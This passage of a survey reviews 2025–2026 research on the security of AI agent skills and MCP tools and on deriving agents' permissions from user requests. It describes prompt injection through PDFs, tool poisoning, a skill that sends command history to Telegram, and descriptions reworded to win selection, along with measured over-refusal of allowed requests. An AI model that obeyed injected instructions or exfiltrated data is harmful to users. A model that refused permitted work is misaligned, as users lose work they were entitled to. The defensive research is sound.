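An agent skill is one kind of add-on, a folder of instructions, and often code, for a task such as filling in PDF forms. Agent Skills' *Specification*, which defines the format, requires a file named SKILL.md that opens with a name and a description of at most 1,024 characters. When an agent starts, it loads the names and descriptions of all its skills. If a skill fits the user's request, the agent reads the instructions in the rest of SKILL.md and runs any scripts they call for. *Agent Skills in the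 Wild* (2026) gathered 31,132 skills in December 2025, about two months after skills first appeared in Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) cites counts for a single marketplace of 15,082 skills that month and 73,193 a month later.

The other kind is a connected tool, a function that the agent calls on a separate program called a server. Most of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. The server supplies each tool's name, description and list of inputs. The language model reads these but does not receive the tool's code.

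### Descriptions compared with code

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. The researchers used a language model to compare the description with the code for 17,030 of the tools; the other 2,170 had no description. Because the model tended to give the answer the question suggested, they asked it once whether the two agreed and once whether they disagreed, then had it settle any conflict between its answers in a third step. This process flagged mismatches in 1,907 tools, or 9.93% of all tools. About 35% of the servers had at least one flagged tool.

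In 35% of the mismatches, the most common type, the description included something the code did not do. Only about a quarter were mainly side effects that the description left out, but some individual cases were serious. One tool was described as converting PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service. Another was described as asking the user before placing an order on an exchange but placed it without asking.

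The true rate of mismatches is probably a little higher. The researchers checked 200 of the mismatches the model reported and found 192 correct. They also checked 200 tools the model had passed and found five mismatches. At those rates, the model missed about 380 mismatches, and about 13% of the described tools have one. The reported recall (the share of mismatches found) is 97.5%, but it comes from a sample in which about half the tools had mismatches. Over the whole collection, recall would be about 83%.

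An earlier study, *Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), compared the code of 10,240 servers with documentation such as readme files. For 1,393 of them (13.6%), less than 80% of the code's functions matched the documentation. The documentation for one trading server, longport-mcp, left out the functions that submit and cancel orders.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?*, compared the scripts of 4,556 skills with the whole of SKILL.md, including the instructions. Two people reviewed every skill and found 428 (9.4%) whose code did something security-relevant that the text did not cover. The group's automated checker caught 413 of these, including 212 in which the code sent a credential, such as a password or access key, to an outside service and the text did not disclose this. The reviewers counted such cases even when the text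 named the service, so some are probably ordinary logins. In another 24.3% of skills, the text was only less detailed than the code. For example, it described a report but not where the script would save it.

A mismatch does not always cause trouble. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found contradictions in about two thirds of 575 skills, then tested agents on 49 tasks built around some of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed by following the error in 30% of runs, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which often noticed the error and recovered, did so in 12%. But the study mostly counted text that overstated what a skill does, and it excluded undocumented functions as typically harmless. Li's group did the reverse, which helps explain why the two studies' rates are so far apart. Fan and Wang's results are therefore weak evidence about hidden behaviour,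 which an agent cannot correct if it never reads the code.

### SkillScope: judging an action by the task

Comparing a skill's text with its code cannot catch excessive actions that the text itself calls for. *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (Wen, Chinn and Bai, 2026) gives the example of a skill whose script only lists files unchanged for a year, but whose instructions tell the agent to delete any that look unused. The script is harmless, but the agent decides which files to delete, and its choices can vary between runs.

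Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, checked instructions as well as code. (He's group built an unrelated tool with the same name.) Wu and Wang's group divides a skill into its metadata, such as the name and description, which the agent uses to select it; its instructions; and its code. One skill they found, deep-work, offers to record periods of concentrated work and chart them. Its instructions also direct the agent to send the report, along with details of the computer and its command history, to someone on the messaging service Telegram, though showing a user last week's chart requires none of this.

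Sending the report would be fine if the user had asked for it. Wu and colleagues therefore define over-privilege for an action *a* under a particular user request *p*, and call it task-conditioned:

over-privileged(a, p) = sensitive(a) and [not authorised(a, p) or unnecessary(a, p)]

Sensitive actions include reading private data, sending data out, running commands and making lasting changes. An action is authorised if the request covers what it does, what data it uses, where the data goes and what side effects the action has. An action is unnecessary if the skill can skip it and still achieve the user's goal while keeping the main steps and effects the request requires.

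SkillScope applies the definition in four steps:

1. It builds a graph of the skill's actions. A language model and some parsing rules break the instructions into units such as ⟨instruction, send, report⟩, and a program analysis does the same for the scripts. Links record the order of the actions, the conditions on them, the data that passes between them, and the places where an instruction runs a script.
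2. A language model compares each action with a profile of the skill's declared purpose, drawn from the metadata and a summary of the instructions. It keeps actions that do not fit, and those that might be proper for one request and not for another.
3. For each path through the graph that reaches a suspect action, a language model writes a user request that should trigger it. SkillScope also creates any files the request needs, such as a small code repository.
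4. It runs the skill twice on each request in an isolated environment, once as published and once with the suspect action disabled. A language model judges from the records whether the request authorised the action and whether the second run still did the job.

The last step resembles the test that Tschantz and colleagues proposed for the physician's X-rays, which asks whether the purpose would have been served less well without the action. SkillScope can disable the action and observe the result, while an auditor of the physician could only imagine it. But SkillScope has a flaw that Tschantz's group avoided by not requiring an action to be necessary. If a skill looks up the same fact in two places, either of which would do, disabling one leaves the result intact, so SkillScope would classify each lookup as unnecessary.

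Wu's group tested SkillScope on 200 skills that people had labelled, half of them as over-privileged. It caught 95 of the 100 over-privileged skills and wrongly reported six of the others. A language model that judged necessity without the two runs caught 82 and wrongly reported 25, so running the skill helped a great deal. MalSkills, the best of six existing scanners, caught 86 and wrongly reported 12 without considering the user's request, so many of the excess actions in the sample must have been obvious whatever the task.

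The researchers then ran SkillScope on 68,312 skills from public marketplaces, and it flagged 6,590 (9.6%). In 5,092 of these, the excess was only in the instructions. The rate is close to the one He's group found, but the two studies mostly count different skills, because He's reviewers accepted anything disclosed in SKILL.md.

The 9.6% figure is uncertain. In the test, SkillScope caught 95% of over-privileged skills and wrongly reported 6% of harmless ones. At those rates, only about 4% of skills would be over-privileged, and about 3,900 of SkillScope's reports, more than half, would be false. Yet when people checked 300 of the reports, they confirmed about 94%. The harmless skills in the test may have been unusually difficult, since Wu's group chose them to cover a range of sensitive operations. The evidence and explanations that SkillScope prepared for the people checking its reports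 may also have swayed them.

### Restricting the excess

When SkillScope finds an action excessive, it keeps the action but adds a condition for running it, because another user may want it. It derives the condition by comparing the requests it tried that justified the action with those that did not. For sending a report to Telegram, the condition is that the user explicitly asked to send it, that the thing to be sent is the report, and that the destination is Telegram. SkillScope writes this into SKILL.md as an instruction. If the action is part of a larger script, a language model splits the script into separate ones, and the new instruction governs which of them the agent runs.

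Revising the 95 over-privileged skills that SkillScope had caught reduced the cases of an action exceeding its task by 89%, from 472 to 54. The agents still completed all 249 legitimate tasks, compared with only 144 when the actions were disabled. The revised skills worked about as well in Claude Code and three other commercial agents. But the evaluation seems to have used the same kinds of request from which SkillScope had derived its conditions, so requests it had not anticipated might produce more errors.

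The restriction is a sentence that the agent is supposed to follow, although the paper's title uses the word "enforcement". In some of the remaining cases, the agent overlooked that sentence among the surrounding text. By contrast, an Android app without the camera permission cannot use the camera directly, regardless of how its instructions or code are written.

### What differs from the app store

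| | Android app | Agent skill | MCP tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the description | Developer | Publisher | Server's developer |
| Who acts on it | User | Mainly the agent | Mainly the agent |
| Declared permissions | Required | Not required | Not required |
| What determines behaviour | Code | Instructions and code | Code |

WHYPER and AutoCog compared each app's description with a permission list that the app had to include. Skills have no such list. Their format has an optional, experimental field named `allowed-tools`, but it lists tools that the agent may use without asking. It doesn't limit the skill to those tools, so a skill may still use tools that the field omits. In December 2025 Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, called the format "quite heavily under-specified". Safety annotations are optional for MCP tools, and Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from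 the MCP Registry Contains*, found them missing from 58.8% of the tools on 400 randomly chosen servers.

Without a list of permissions, a checker has to work out what an add-on does from its code, its instructions or a trial run before it can judge whether the description explains that behavior. The checker also can't use AutoCog's method, which learns from declared permissions. However, it can read a skill's instructions, which are far more detailed than an app's description.

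*Skill Roulette* (2026) cites a sample of public skills in which 26.4% had no description, although the format requires one and agents use it to choose skills. The wording of a description affects which skill an agent chooses. The paper also reports an attempt to shorten the descriptions of 600 skills, in which the agent's choice of skill stayed the same for only 252 without further repairs.

Publishers therefore write descriptions to get their skills chosen. *Optimizing descriptions*, the Agent Skills format's own guide, recommends phrasing the description as an instruction to the agent ("Use this skill when…") and advises authors to "err on the side of being pushy". It also recommends describing what the user wants to achieve rather than how the skill works. This advice is reasonable for getting a useful skill to run, but an author who follows it will tend to leave out the file access and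 network use that a checker would look for.

An attacker can use the same technique. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) offered agents a choice between an original skill and a variant that did the same job but had a reworded description. Every model tested chose the variant more often than chance, and two chose it more than 80% of the time on average. App developers also padded their descriptions with keywords to appear in more searches, but a person still had to decide to install the app.

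WHYPER's assumption that authors are honest does not hold for agent skills. Pandita and colleagues expected people to notice an invented feature when they read the description, but if the agent selects a skill, the user may see only the result. A marketplace can still remove a skill for a false statement, but only after someone has compared the statement with what the skill does. Skill authors also have more to gain from lying than Android developers did, because a false description that passes the check can also lead the agent to run the skill.

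A description can be accurate and still do harm. In tool poisoning, an attacker puts instructions for the agent in a tool's description. Shi and colleagues point out that such a description may be consistent with itself, and a checker that only tests whether the text explains the code's behaviour could miss the attack.

SkillScope depends less on the publisher's honesty because its final test checks a skill against a user's request, as do the systems that derive an agent's privileges from the user's own words. But SkillScope writes those requests itself, partly from the publisher's text, and it also takes the profile for its earlier screening from that text. If deep-work's description had said that the skill backs up the user's command history to Telegram, the language model might have accepted the transfer as part of the skill's purpose and never passed it on for testing. Wu's group meant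 SkillScope to address publishers who misstate a skill's purpose, but the group's results do not show how often SkillScope catches them.

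## Deriving an AI agent's privileges from the user's request, 2025–2026

From 2025, researchers tried to use the real requests an agent receives, rather than test requests like those SkillScope invents, to determine what the agent should be able to do while carrying out each one. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, points out that many companies give an agent one fixed set of credentials covering everything its role might need. If the agent makes a mistake, or obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document, it can use any of those credentials.

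### Four rights for one email

Suppose an office worker tells an agent, "Email Priya the third-quarter figures." The agent can use the company's email, address book and shared files. It needs four rights to do the job.

| Right | Do the words name it? | How narrow it could be |
|---|---|---|
| Send an email | Yes | One message, to Priya |
| Read the third-quarter figures | Yes | One file |
| Look up Priya's address | No | One contact |
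| Search the files for the figures | No | The names, and perhaps the contents, of many files |

The user has no reason to mention the last two, because any colleague would understand that the job includes them. File search is also the hardest of the four to limit, because the agent has to look through other files to find the one it needs.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls what is missing an authorization envelope, a machine-checkable record that limits the operations, objects, recipients and time a task may involve. A request like "triage these tickets" states only a goal. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example "Handle my travel", which sets no spending limit and leaves open whether the agent may buy a nonrefundable ticket. The request about Priya is more specific, but it doesn't settle which Priya the user means if the company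 employs two, or whether a draft of the figures would do.

### Certificates that can only narrow

In June 2026 Zhu and Wang proposed a gateway that sits between the agent and the company's systems and turns each request into an intent certificate. The certificate lists the kinds of action the request allows (such as reading, creating, deleting or exporting), the records those actions may touch, and limits on their effects. It also includes a level of confidence in the gateway's interpretation of the request and an expiry time. The gateway can fill in the certificate using either fixed rules or a language model.

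Before the agent plans anything, the gateway hides every tool the certificate doesn't cover, so an agent asked to summarise this month's records never sees the export tool. When the agent calls one of the remaining tools, the gateway checks the call's details against the certificate. If the user asked for a new entry of 23.50 and the agent tries to create one of 2,350, the gateway blocks the call or prompts the user.

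A certificate can take rights away but never add any. For a request *u* and an agent application *a*,

P_session(u) ⪯ P_static(a)

where P_static is what the company allows the agent in general, P_session is what it may do for this request, and ⪯ means "no more permissive than". This holds even if the model misreads the request completely. Keeping the agent within what the user asked for is a stronger promise, and it depends on an accurate certificate.

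Some requests need a separate certificate for each step. For "find duplicate records, show them to me, and delete the one I approve", the gateway issues one certificate for reading and, once the user has picked a record, another for deletion. The request about Priya would probably need a reading certificate to find her address and the file, then a sending certificate that names both. Zhu and Wang classify sending data out as a high-risk export, so the user would also have to approve the email.

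The approach is weakest at filling in the certificates. Zhu and Wang tested three language models with openly available weights on 55 invented requests each. The models identified the kind of action correctly for 73% to 85% of the requests, but the exact records for only 18% to 58%. In the Priya example, this would mean they could usually tell that the user wanted an email sent, but often couldn't identify which file.

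### Leases with an owner for every field

*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, September 2026) presents IntentCap, which also lets a language model propose the rights. The proposal is a lease that specifies an operation, its object and arguments, how often the agent may perform it, and when the right ends. A fixed program called the checker accepts or rejects the proposal, so nobody has to trust the model.

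IntentCap sorts everything the agent reads into four sources: the user's request, workflow instructions such as a skill, the tools' own definitions, and content the agent encounters while running, such as files and web pages. Each field of a lease can be filled from only one designated source.

In the paper's example, a user picks two PDF files and asks the agent to extract their tables, save them as spreadsheets, and open one issue in a named GitHub repository. The language model drafts a lease for opening one issue. The text of the issue may come from the PDFs, but the repository's name has to come from the user, and the lease must point to the place in the user's request where the name appears. If a PDF contains hidden instructions to post to an attacker's repository, the checker finds no such place and refuses. It would also refuse if the agent mistook a table heading for the repository's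 name.

Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four existing collections of agent tests, and IntentCap's checker wrongly accepted none. It also covered all 3,813 legitimate actions in a separate set. Because these were recorded events, the results don't show how often a live agent would finish its work under IntentCap or what an attacker who studied the checker could do.

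In the request about Priya, the user gave only her name, and her address is in the address book, which IntentCap would treat as something found at run time. Read strictly, the rule would stop the address book from supplying the recipient. Zheng's group allows some mixing of sources where the user has authorised a way of choosing, and "the contact named Priya" might qualify, but the paper doesn't work through such a case. This case seems to need the distinction Zhou and Zhang (2026) draw in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, where a trusted directory can supply evidence about who the recipient is without gaining any authority to approve a new one.

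### Needs the text leaves out

Android researchers had already encountered needs that app descriptions leave unstated. In AutoCog's evaluation, readers found that only 2% of the descriptions explained the GET_TASKS permission, and better language processing could not have found an explanation in the rest.

Requests to agents also leave things out. Noyan wrote 600 task descriptions for six departments of an invented company and labelled each with which of 15 permissions it needed. An outside expert who relabelled the tasks agreed almost perfectly with these labels. Noyan then tested three programs on 100 of the tasks: Claude Haiku 4.5, a general language model from 2025, given six examples; RoBERTa-large, a much smaller model trained on the other 500 tasks; and a simple statistical baseline that counts words.

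| | Tasks missing a needed permission | Tasks given an unneeded one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11% | 42% |
| RoBERTa-large | 21% | 23% |
| Word counts | 43% | 33% |

On phones, the omissions in app descriptions were concentrated in a few permissions, which a designer could handle separately, as AutoCog's did. RoBERTa-large's omissions were spread almost evenly over 12 of the 15 permissions, and Noyan found no fixed rule that would correct enough of them.

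Other tests found the same two errors together. In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) gave models a programming task and its surroundings and asked them to list the files the agent would be allowed to read, change or run. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), which summarises this work, leading models withheld access that tasks needed and granted access they did not. The summary also cites FORTIS, a test in which errors rose when requests were incomplete.

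But agents have an advantage here, because their tools come with descriptions of their inputs. The documentation WHYPER used described what a phone could do but not why anyone would want it, so it had no entry for blowing out a candle. With an agent, an email tool needs an address and a lookup tool returns one, so a program that reads both descriptions can work out that "Email Priya" requires a lookup. The system in *Contextual Agent Security* (2025) also uses tool documentation. It gives a policy generator that documentation, the user's request and some trusted background, and a fixed program then enforces the resulting policy.

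*CAPMAS* (2026) is the best evidence that the gap can be narrowed. It trains a small model to map requests and tool descriptions into a shared space by meaning, so that a question about a project leader's salary lands near a tool for finding project information by name. For about 91% of requests, the model retrieved every privilege the task needed while choosing at most ten of 3,176 tools. The requests were synthetic, and the model had seen all the tool descriptions in training. Ten tools may also be many more than a task requires, so the result is better evidence about missing privileges than about excess ones.

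*Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes treating the text of the task as the authorization and asking the user to clarify any unclear reference in it. AutoCog could not ask for clarification, because the developer who wrote a vague description was not there to answer.

### No crowd of similar requests

AutoCog learned from 37,845 apps which phrases explain a permission, and CHABADA compared a weather app with other weather apps. A user's one-time request to an AI agent has no similar group for comparison and no earlier versions with recorded permissions.

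*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model and the choices of similar users to predict whether a user would let an agent share a piece of data. Its high-confidence predictions were right 94.4% of the time. For users with no history, its accuracy was 66.9%, and one to four earlier choices raised this by 10.8%. The system predicts what someone would allow, which can differ from what the task needs.

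Another substitute is what a language model learned in training. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, tested this on app permissions, as in the mobile research. They collected 14,682 decisions from 307 smartphone users on whether 14 popular Android apps should get access to resources such as the camera and contacts. Some questions gave only the app and the permission, and others described what the user was doing at the time. Six language models then answered the same questions.

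The best model agreed with the majority of users on 86% of the questions. All six models allowed the six requests that the researchers had picked as plainly necessary for an app, such as camera access for taking a picture. Results varied on the six requests picked as plainly unnecessary.

| Decider | Unneeded requests refused, of 6 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GPT-5 | 6 |
| GPT-4o, Mistral Medium 3 | 5 |
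| Majority of users | 4 |
| Grok 3, DeepSeek-V3 | 3 |

Some models accepted reasons that merely sounded plausible, for example that a booking app needs the user's location because it offers services tied to a place. AutoCog made a similar mistake when it accepted "VoIP" as an explanation for why an app needs the microphone.

Majority opinion is a doubtful standard. Users refused the plainly unneeded requests only 55% of the time, so a system that learned from them would learn to grant too much, much as AutoCog could learn excessive permissions from over-privileged apps. The models also already knew these apps. Groschupp and colleagues warn that a model knows less about a company's private software, which is where many agents work.

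Rarely requested permissions are also hard to infer. Applications Info needed only one permission, and PerRec ranked it 48th because almost no other app had requested it. In Noyan's test, too, permissions that were scarce in the training data caused the most errors. When Noyan replaced the model's judgment on sending email outside the company with a fixed list of approved cases, the share of tasks missing a permission fell from 21% to 18%. If Priya worked for a supplier, such a list might work better for her than a statistical guess.

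### Who wrote the text

App descriptions are written by developers, who want the permissions, so WHYPER had to assume that they were honest. A system that reads the user's request doesn't seem to need that assumption, because the request comes from the person whose data is at stake, who gains nothing by exaggerating what the agent needs.

This advantage lasts only as long as the system can tell the user's words from everything else the agent reads. Zhu and Wang accept only the user's authenticated message as grounds for a certificate, excluding attachments, web pages and the agent's own earlier output. When Zheng's group treated all four of IntentCap's sources as one trusted text, the checker accepted 3,593 (94%) of the 3,823 events it should have refused. Noyan concedes that an attacker who can alter a task description will get past his classifier, which will grant whatever the text seems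 to need.

Groschupp and colleagues had to make the same assumption as WHYPER, that no developer would write an app's description to trick the model, for instance by adding that the app "requires location access at all times to work". Their results therefore apply to apps that request more permissions than they need, but don't show how well the models would work on deceptive descriptions.

*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) treats the user's request as something to check against an intent profile, which sets out the agent's mission, permitted tasks, tools, data and forbidden behaviour. A program extracts the profile from the company's policies, the role the agent fills and the developer's configuration. Where these conflict, company policy overrides the role, and the role overrides the developer's configuration. If the company deployed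 its agent to plan travel, the request about Priya would be out of scope, even if it came from an honest employee and the agent's credentials covered email and files.

To test the idea, Copty's group built 887 example interactions with 35 agents and had a classifier sort them into legitimate, out of scope, abusive (trying to turn the agent to another use) and malicious. They scored the classifier by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where a positive is an interaction it puts in the class being scored.

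| Text given to the classifier | Average F1, four classes | F1, out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Raw information about the agent | 45% | 8% |
| Intent profile | 79% | 76% |

About half of the improvement came from recognising harmless requests that are not the agent's job. The average for the other three classes also rose, from about 57% to about 80%. The profile only puts existing rules into a fixed structure, without adding new authority. A language model wrote the examples to fit labels chosen in advance, so the classes may be easier to separate than they would be in an office. The gain is still large, and it suggests that a statement of purpose is much more useful when it also records what lies outside the purpose, which app developers had no reason to write down.

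### How much one right covers

An Android permission covers a whole resource for the life of the app, and the studies of screens and data flows showed how much an app can misuse even a justified permission. The same rights to read files and send email that let an agent send Priya the figures would also let it send the payroll to a stranger.

The permission systems that web services use have the same weakness. "Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents" notes that a right such as `files.read` doesn't record the purpose, the relevant documents, the permitted recipients or when the task is done. "Beyond OAuth" describes the problem in terms of operators (kinds of action) and operands (the things they apply to). A user might ask an agent to transfer a quarter of the balance in one bank account to another. No fixed permission can express "a quarter of the balance", so the user has to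 authorise transfers in general, which exceeds what the task needs. This excess grows as tasks become more exact.

Choosing permissions for each task helps even when the permissions are coarse. Noyan weighted each permission by its risk and calculated how much each measure reduced total exposure compared with granting the agent every permission. Limiting the agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the exposure, and adding the task classifier raised this to 84.4%. The 84.4% figure slightly overstates the classifier's benefit, since wrongly withheld permissions also count as exposure removed.

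Coarse permissions work poorly when the danger comes from combining them. Noyan also used the company's policy to derive rules against certain combinations of permissions, as a fallback in case the classifier failed. In the three departments they affected, these rules removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the exposure but blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks. Even the request about Priya requires both reading company data and sending email, as a theft would, and differs from a theft only in the file and the recipient.

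Earlier research on purpose had produced finer rules, from trees of purposes to the conditions in SmartAuth's policies, but the details mostly came from people or code. An agent has to get them from the user's request, and Zhu and Wang's three models were worst at this. It seems easier to judge a definite action after the fact, but a gateway has to decide beforehand, for example before an email goes out. Wu and colleagues found that the language model that makes SkillScope's final decision identified excessive actions with 93% precision and recall when given what a skill did with and without an action.

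### When a mistake stops the task

A system that grants an agent only the rights it infers from a request has the same problem as a tool that writes an app's manifest, since missing a right can stop the task. The risk of failure grows with the number of rights a task needs, because the task fails if any one is absent.

AutoCog's recall was 92%. If a program had the same 92% chance of finding each right that a request implies, and its errors were independent, its chance of finding all *n* rights would be 0.92ⁿ.

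| Rights the task needs | Chance that the agent gets all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92% |
| 2 | 85% |
| 4 (the email to Priya) | 72% |
| 5 | 66% |
| 10 | 43% |

A tool that looks excellent by the standards of the mobile research would miss at least one right in about a third of tasks that need five. To identify all five in 95% of such tasks, it would have to find each right about 99% of the time.

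The calculation assumes that misses are independent, which is probably false. A vague request may hide several needs at once, so the misses would fall on the same tasks. With 92% recall for each of five rights, the share of tasks that get every right they need could lie anywhere between 60%, if no two misses ever coincide, and 92%, if they always do. The calculation is also optimistic because AutoCog's recall covers only descriptions in which readers found an explanation, whereas the wording in the Priya example doesn't mention two of the four rights.

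Measurements suggest that current models do better than 66%. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the agent everything it needed in 89% of Noyan's tasks and the CAPMAS model in about 91%, though neither figure is for tasks with exactly five needs. Noyan had decided beforehand that a system used to block actions in a company should leave fewer than 10% of tasks short of a permission and have an average precision of at least 90%. Neither model met this standard at any of the six settings he tried. Haiku came closest on missing permissions, leaving 10% of tasks short, but its precision at that setting was about 70%.

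One remedy is to refer doubtful cases to the user. Groschupp and colleagues calculated the results of doing this with GPT-4o, which was given each user's own statement about privacy. The model decided only when it was confident enough, and it needed far more confidence to allow a request than to refuse one. With the strictest threshold for approvals, it decided 64% of the requests and never allowed one that the user had refused, but in 30% of its decisions it refused something the user had allowed. Out of 100 requests, it would thus have sent about 36 to the user and wrongly refused about 19.

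Some of those refusals may have been better decisions than the users' approvals. In a follow-up, people who had allowed a request saw the model's reasons for refusing it, and about 60% then agreed with the model. Groschupp's group could not tell whether the reasons were right or only persuasive. Permission prompts are also of little use if users nearly always accept them, and "Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning" cites an acceptance rate of about 93%.

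Tests of the full system show that strict control can make an agent less useful. Zhu and Wang ran the three language models through the gateway on 34 invented tasks, three times each. Of 198 trials with an attack or an ambiguous request, 40 ended in a draft action that the user had not asked for, but none of these drafts took effect. Of 108 ordinary trials, none finished without a person's review. In 36 the agent produced a draft for approval, and in 67 it called a tool incorrectly. Most of the failures therefore came from the models' own errors. The researchers also ran no comparison without certificates, so neither the safety nor the lost usefulness can be attributed to the certificates alone. When they re-examined the trials, they found that stricter checks of amounts and records would have cut the unwanted drafts from 40 to 0 and the useful ones from 36 to 15.

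Neither BOXMATE nor SmartAuth reported both the attacks stopped and the legitimate actions blocked on the same apps. *Ajar* (2026) proposes a way to measure both for agents. Ordinary tests cover only the calls an agent happens to propose, so a defence that would allow anything can look perfect if the agent proposes no harmful calls. *Ajar* pauses a task partway, for instance after an agent has read a landlord's notice and listed the user's standing orders at the bank. It then presents the defence with several possible next calls, such as changing the right standing order or changing a different one to pay an account the user never named. A perfect defence allows every call the task needs and refuses all the others, so a gateway that blocks everything also fails.

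### Whether an agent is like an app at all

All these comparisons assume that reading a request resembles reading an app's description. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) argue that the Android model does not fit agents. An app generally has one purpose, its developer chooses the permissions, and anyone can analyse the code to see whether it needs them. With agents, they write, "there is no app developer and there is no app". The agent in effect writes a new program for each request from the user.

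In their example, a user tells a web-browsing agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, "that we're done". The right policy lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and denies it everything else in GitLab. Nobody could have written this policy before the user made the request. The permissions an agent needs also depend on how it decides to do the job. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent can process records locally or send them to an outside service, which discloses them. The agent could likewise send Priya the file itself or a link to it, and a link would require permission to change who can open the file, so her request has no single set of necessary permissions for a program to find.

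This is partly a difference of degree. Somebody does write general rules for most workplace agents, and both Noyan's limits for each department and Copty's profiles rely on them, so the request only has to narrow an existing policy. A request also describes a job better than an app's description does in one respect, because it concerns a single occasion. Noyan thinks this makes control by task practical for the first time, since human employees never wrote down each task in machine-readable form before starting it.

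An agent has no fixed program to analyze, but it can sometimes write one. In CaMeL, a system described by Christodorescu and colleagues, the agent first writes code to carry out the request. Other software can then trace where that code sends data, much as FlowDroid does for an app. MiniScope, which Zhou and Zhang survey, selects permissions to cover the agent's proposed plan. This determines which permissions the plan needs, but not whether the plan is a good one. If the agent chose to share a link with the whole company, a system that trusted the plan would grant that permission, just as Stowaway accepted whatever an app's code used.

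The objection is strongest when a user makes further requests. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine that the user who asked for the comment next says "summarize issue 745 for me". The agent now needs different rights, and it may already have read text that an attacker wrote. Clearing its memory would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned. An app's permissions seldom change while someone is using it, so the mobile researchers never had to solve this problem. Suppose the worker who emailed Priya then writes, "Now send her the forecast too." A gateway that used only the new sentence could not identify "her", and one that used the whole conversation would need a way to determine which parts to trust.
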